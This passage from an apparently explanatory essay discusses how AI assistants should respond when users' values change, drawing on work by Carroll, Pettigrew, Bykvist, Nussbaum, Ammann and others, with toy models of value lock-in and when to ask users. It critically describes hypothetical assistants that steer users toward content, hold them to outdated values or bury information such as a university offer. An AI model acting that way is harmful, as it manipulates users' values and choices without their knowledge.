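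Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she rates nudges at 100, including those she gets while tired, and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. But many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least hesitate to do the same with Diana.

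The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often, because they are tiny and the researchers chose the numbers. Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no single definition of the best behavior when people's wants change. They take some comfort in the fact that, even without one, people usually manage to help friends who change.

### How an old picture holds a person back

Lock-in doesn't require a system that sets out to preserve anyone's wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that simply behaves consistently with a slightly outdated picture of its user. The values that would suit the user's life best drift steadily as circumstances change, and the user's own values follow some way behind. In a simplified version with one user, the delay in steps is

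Delay = (1 + α/λ) / w

Here w is how quickly the person adapts to new circumstances on their own, α (alpha) is how strongly the assistant pulls them toward its picture of them, and λ (lambda) is how quickly it updates that picture.

If each step is a week, then under the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the assistant's pull increases the lag between Ana's circumstances and her values from 20 weeks to 40. If the assistant updates its picture five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 weeks.

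In the same model, the assistant's picture of Ana's values always lags 1/λ steps, or 10 weeks, behind her actual values, no matter how strongly the assistant pulls her. A stronger pull therefore holds her further back without making the picture any less accurate, so she couldn't detect the problem by judging how well the assistant knows her.

The model contains no data from real people. It assumes that some set of values is best for a person at each moment, and that the assistant always pulls the person toward their past values. An assistant that introduced Ana to new ideas could instead speed up her change. Still, the model gives a reason for the assistant to update quickly, which conflicts with the need to ignore passing whims.

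### The earlier self

People sometimes act on values they no longer hold, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends this. His argument can be put as follows:

1. A person can want something without wanting it only for as long as the want lasts.
2. Earlier selves often make sacrifices that benefit later selves.
3. It is reasonable to give some weight to the wishes of someone whose sacrifices benefited you, even after they are gone.
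4. An earlier self is enough like another person for this to apply.
5. So it is reasonable to give some weight to what your earlier selves wanted.

For the first premise, Pettigrew quotes Parfit, who as a young man most wanted to be a poet. This desire didn't depend on whether he would still want it later. For the third, Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is undecided and goes partly for her grandmother's sake, few people would call that a mistake.

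Pettigrew then applies the argument to Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with friends to practice, and studied hard so she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Today she is offered a place at university because of the school results she worked for in those years, and some friends ask her to join their band.

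Giving her earlier self some weight may not change her decision. Suppose her earlier self rates the band 10 and physics 4, and her present self rates the band 3 and physics 8. With a weighted average, the kind of rule Pettigrew favors, the band wins only if the earlier self gets more than 45% of the weight. Pettigrew thinks the weight should depend on how closely the selves are connected, for example through sacrifices, memories and shared values. Like the sum of Bob's scores, the average requires a common scale for the ratings of different selves.

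The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. A more serious objection is that Roshni's grandmother never stopped wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine has stopped wanting to be a musician. Giving up a project may be what frees a person from it. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never changed their minds either, because each ceased to exist with its values intact. That reply works only if a person is a group of separate selves. Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of selves with different values in a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, but many people would not accept that description.

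Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives Blandine a reason to consider. Her assistant isn't entitled to weigh that reason for her, for instance by burying the university's offer under messages from the band.

A user's earlier values have a stronger claim if the user left instructions to uphold them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she orders fast food and tells it to disregard the rule. If she is acting on a craving, an assistant that gives in fails her in the situation she planned for. If she has thought about it and would now rather enjoy her food, refusing locks her into her old values, even though she asked for the rule.

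### The present self

Most assistants do what the user asks now, and there is a good argument for that:

1. The present person, together with their later selves, has to live with what the assistant does.
2. The earlier self is no longer there to benefit or suffer.
3. People are usually the best authorities on what they care about now.
4. So the assistant should serve what the person cares about now.

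Pettigrew denies the second premise, since he thinks that fulfilling the wishes of the dead can benefit them. The conclusion is also harder to apply than it looks, because a present request may not express a present value. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who takes pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them. Brenda's values, however, really have changed. She was also an atheist, but on a trip to Rome Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her so much that she converted. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a priest.

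Bill and Brenda make the same request after similar lives. An assistant would override Brenda's new faith if it treated every late change as temptation, but taking every request at face value would mean helping Bill do something he may still, deep down, be determined not to do.

Some choices also affect the preferences by which a person will later judge the result. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. Bykvist argues that they should compare how they would feel about each life while leading it. Suppose that if they married, they would rate married life 6 and single life 8, and that if they stayed single, they would rate single life 4 and married life 9. On this view, they should marry, because they would rate married life 6 while married and single life only 4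 while single.

The same numbers show why well-being is hard to define for such a person. Single life would be better for them according to the preferences they would have after marrying, but married life would be better according to how satisfied they would be with the life they actually led. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a theory of well-being risks contradicting itself if it uses people's preferences to settle which of two lives is better for them and their desires to settle whether a life is good for them.

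The main problem with serving the present self is that someone may have shaped what it wants. A believing Bob is delighted with conspiracy content, and on Bykvist's test his life as a believer, at 100 a step, beats his old life, at 10. Bykvist is writing about what is prudent for the person choosing, so it doesn't follow that a company may choose for Bob. But an assistant that measures its success by whether users now get what they ask for can't tell whether Bob or the company made the choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes any approach that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, because it cannot distinguish respecting people's agency from shaping what they come to want. It adds that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments, as Alice's order for fast food might.

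### The informed self

Perhaps an assistant should serve neither the earlier nor the present self, but the person as they would be with better information and better options:

1. Some wants exist only because a person lacks information or has got used to having no better option.
2. With the information, or with a real alternative, the person would drop these wants.
3. Satisfying a want that the person would drop for such reasons does them little good.
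4. So the assistant should serve what the person would want if they were informed and had real options.

Adaptive preferences are wants that come from having no better option. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this kind of adaptation, which people don't notice, from deliberately learning to want less. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who had come to accept lower pay than men, or violence at home, as part of a woman's lot. If their acceptance set the standard, nobody would owe them anything better. Nussbaum therefore argues for judging people's situations by what they are able to do and be, as well as by what they say they want.

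A lack of skill can have the same effect as a lack of options. If Ana decided in January that stews were overrated because hers kept failing, her dislike was a case of sour grapes. When she learns to make them and starts to enjoy them, her January opinion deserves little weight, even if it was sincere. Likewise, if Nadia loses the ability to code and then decides that coding was never interesting, her assistant should be slow to record a new value.

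But adaptation is not always a defect. If a cure brought back a patient's love of running, that wouldn't show they had been wrong to care more about friends while ill. The second and third premises therefore need a way to separate unhealthy adaptation from wisdom, and people disagree about where to draw the line.

A stronger objection is that nobody can observe the informed self. Carroll and colleagues note that it may require a state of mind that no real person could reach, and that a designer who picks one version of a person as correct is making a moral judgment. There may also be several informed selves. L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience suggests that a person who knows what parenthood is like may value different things from one who knows what a long life without children is like, and nobody can be both. An assistant that guesses at the informed self could easily override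 a real change, for example by deciding that a fully informed Leo would want to perform.

More modestly, the assistant can give the actual person the missing information, or a chance to try the missing option, and then accept what they choose, which avoids much of this objection. If Leo watches a few lessons and hears from people who gave up performing, and still wants to teach, the assistant has no good reason to keep attributing his choice to nerves.

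### How the change came about

One can also ask whether the change happened in an acceptable way, rather than which self should win. The researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in the essay series *The Value Change Problem*. Ammann argues from three premises: human values can change, only some changes are problematic, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. What happens to Bob is an example of the first problem, and lock-in is an example of the second.

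On this view, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that led to it. If two people both come to love jazz, one in an acceptable way and the other not, the difference must lie in how they came to love it. Ammann proposes judging the process by how far people determine it themselves. By that standard, the change Leo worked toward in his year on Schoenberg was legitimate, and an assistant that quietly swapped in easier pieces would have prevented it.

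Self-determination is a matter of degree, though, and its parts can conflict. Alice freely chose a rule that restricts her later choices, so both enforcing it and dropping it respect one of her decisions. Being free to ignore an influence isn't enough for self-determination. Ana could have ignored the assistant's praise for ambitious cooking at any time, but she had no reason to if she didn't realize it was affecting her.

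The approach suggests that an assistant could record its own part in a change, since it usually can't see how the rest of the person's life contributed. If it tracks which dishes it promoted and praised, it can tell Ana and ask whether she welcomes the result. Her approval would still be imperfect evidence, because a believing Bob would approve too.

### When to ask

Asking has a cost, so it helps to work out when a question is worth it. Let q be the probability that Ana's values have changed. Suppose that wrongly keeping her old profile costs 10, wrongly rewriting it costs 4, and asking her costs 1. The first cost is the highest here because, as with the groceries, she would be paying for things she now objects to. On average, then:

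- Keeping the old profile costs 10q.
- Rewriting it costs 4(1 − q).
- Asking costs 1, if her answer is always right.

The assistant should keep the profile when q is below 0.10, ask when q is between 0.10 and 0.75, and rewrite the profile when q is above 0.75. If it can't ask, it should keep the profile when q is below about 0.29 and rewrite it otherwise.

Suppose that Ana's answer is right only 80% of the time, whether or not her values have changed, and that the assistant follows it. The expected loss from asking is then 1 for the question plus a fifth of the loss from whichever error is possible, or 1.8 + 1.2q in total. The range of q in which asking is best shrinks to about 0.20 to 0.42.

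| Chance that her values changed | Keep | Rewrite | Ask, always right | Ask, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **0.5** | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.4 | **1.0** | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | **1.0** | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.6 | **1.0** | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | **0.4** | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The bold figures mark the best option when answers are always right. If answers are right 80% of the time, the assistant should ask in only one of these five cases, at 0.30. At 0.15 it should keep the profile, and at 0.60 it should rewrite it. If answers are right less than about two-thirds of the time, asking is never the best option.

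To use these thresholds, the assistant needs an estimate of q. A single surprising choice is weak evidence, because people contradict themselves even when nothing important has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, with some cases repeated within and across sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs.

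Suppose Ana would contradict her old profile 13% of the time by chance and 90% of the time if her values had changed. If the assistant starts with a 5% chance that they have changed, one contradiction raises this probability, q, to about 0.27, which is high enough to justify asking her even if her answers are right only 80% of the time. A second raises it to about 0.72 and a third to about 0.95, at which point the assistant should rewrite the profile. These figures assume that her chance contradictions are independent, but if she is ill for a week, she may contradict her profile every evening for the same temporary reason.

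The kidney study also shows that counting contradictions can't explain why someone's choices changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations over time, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. An assistant should ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that comes from working out what matters.

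The calculation also leaves out reversible steps. If the assistant keeps a copy of the old profile and can restore it as soon as Ana objects, the loss from wrongly rewriting might be 1 instead of 4. Trying the new profile then has an average loss of 1 − q, which is less than the loss from asking unless q is zero. The assistant should keep the old profile if q is below about 0.09 and otherwise try the new one. Such a trial suits dinner suggestions, but not actions that are hard to undo, such as ordering half a cow or sending a message telling Leo's teacher that he has given up performing.

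Repeated questions also get more annoying. If the penalty for the next question is 2 instead of 1, asking is best only at probabilities between 0.20 and 0.50, even if Ana's answers are always right. Above a penalty of about 2.9, asking is never best. Annoyed people may also answer carelessly, which narrows the range further. An assistant that asks about every odd choice may therefore have used up Ana's patience by the time she gives up meat.

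Which error does more harm also varies from case to case. For Alice, wrongly dropping the rule about unhealthy food could be worse than wrongly keeping it, and if she is asked while hungry, her answer may reflect only the craving. It would be better to ask her at another time, or to agree in advance on how she can cancel the rule, such as by confirming the next morning.

Finally, q covers only Ana's values, but her skill may also have changed. If the assistant makes one decision about her whole profile, it will either keep the beginner's advice along with her old values or discard both. It should ask about her skill and her values separately. Ana might then say she no longer needs reminders to brown the meat but still wants dinner on the table by seven.
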